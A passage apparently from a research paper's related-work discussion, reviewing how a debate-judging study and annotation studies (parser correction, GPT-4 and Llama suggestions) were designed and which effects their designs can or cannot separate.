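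*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* scored each AI judge on the same questions with transcripts in several formats, such as a full debate and the opening arguments alone, to separate the effect of format from that of difficulty. The comparison is between formats, so it does not show how much two debates in the same format vary, and no key writer read the transcripts.

Annotation studies come closer to including the key. Berzak and colleagues randomised which parser's output each corrector saw, but they scored only the parsers against the resulting keys, not people who had read the same output. Schroeder and colleagues had a blind group and groups who saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama. Each model produced only one set of suggestions per excerpt, so the effect of that particular set can't be separated from the effect of the model's general tendencies. The team released its annotations,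 so other researchers could test whether two people who saw GPT-4's suggestions agree more often than one who saw GPT-4's and one who saw Llama's. This would measure how seeing the same model's suggestions affects agreement among paid online workers, but not among experts.
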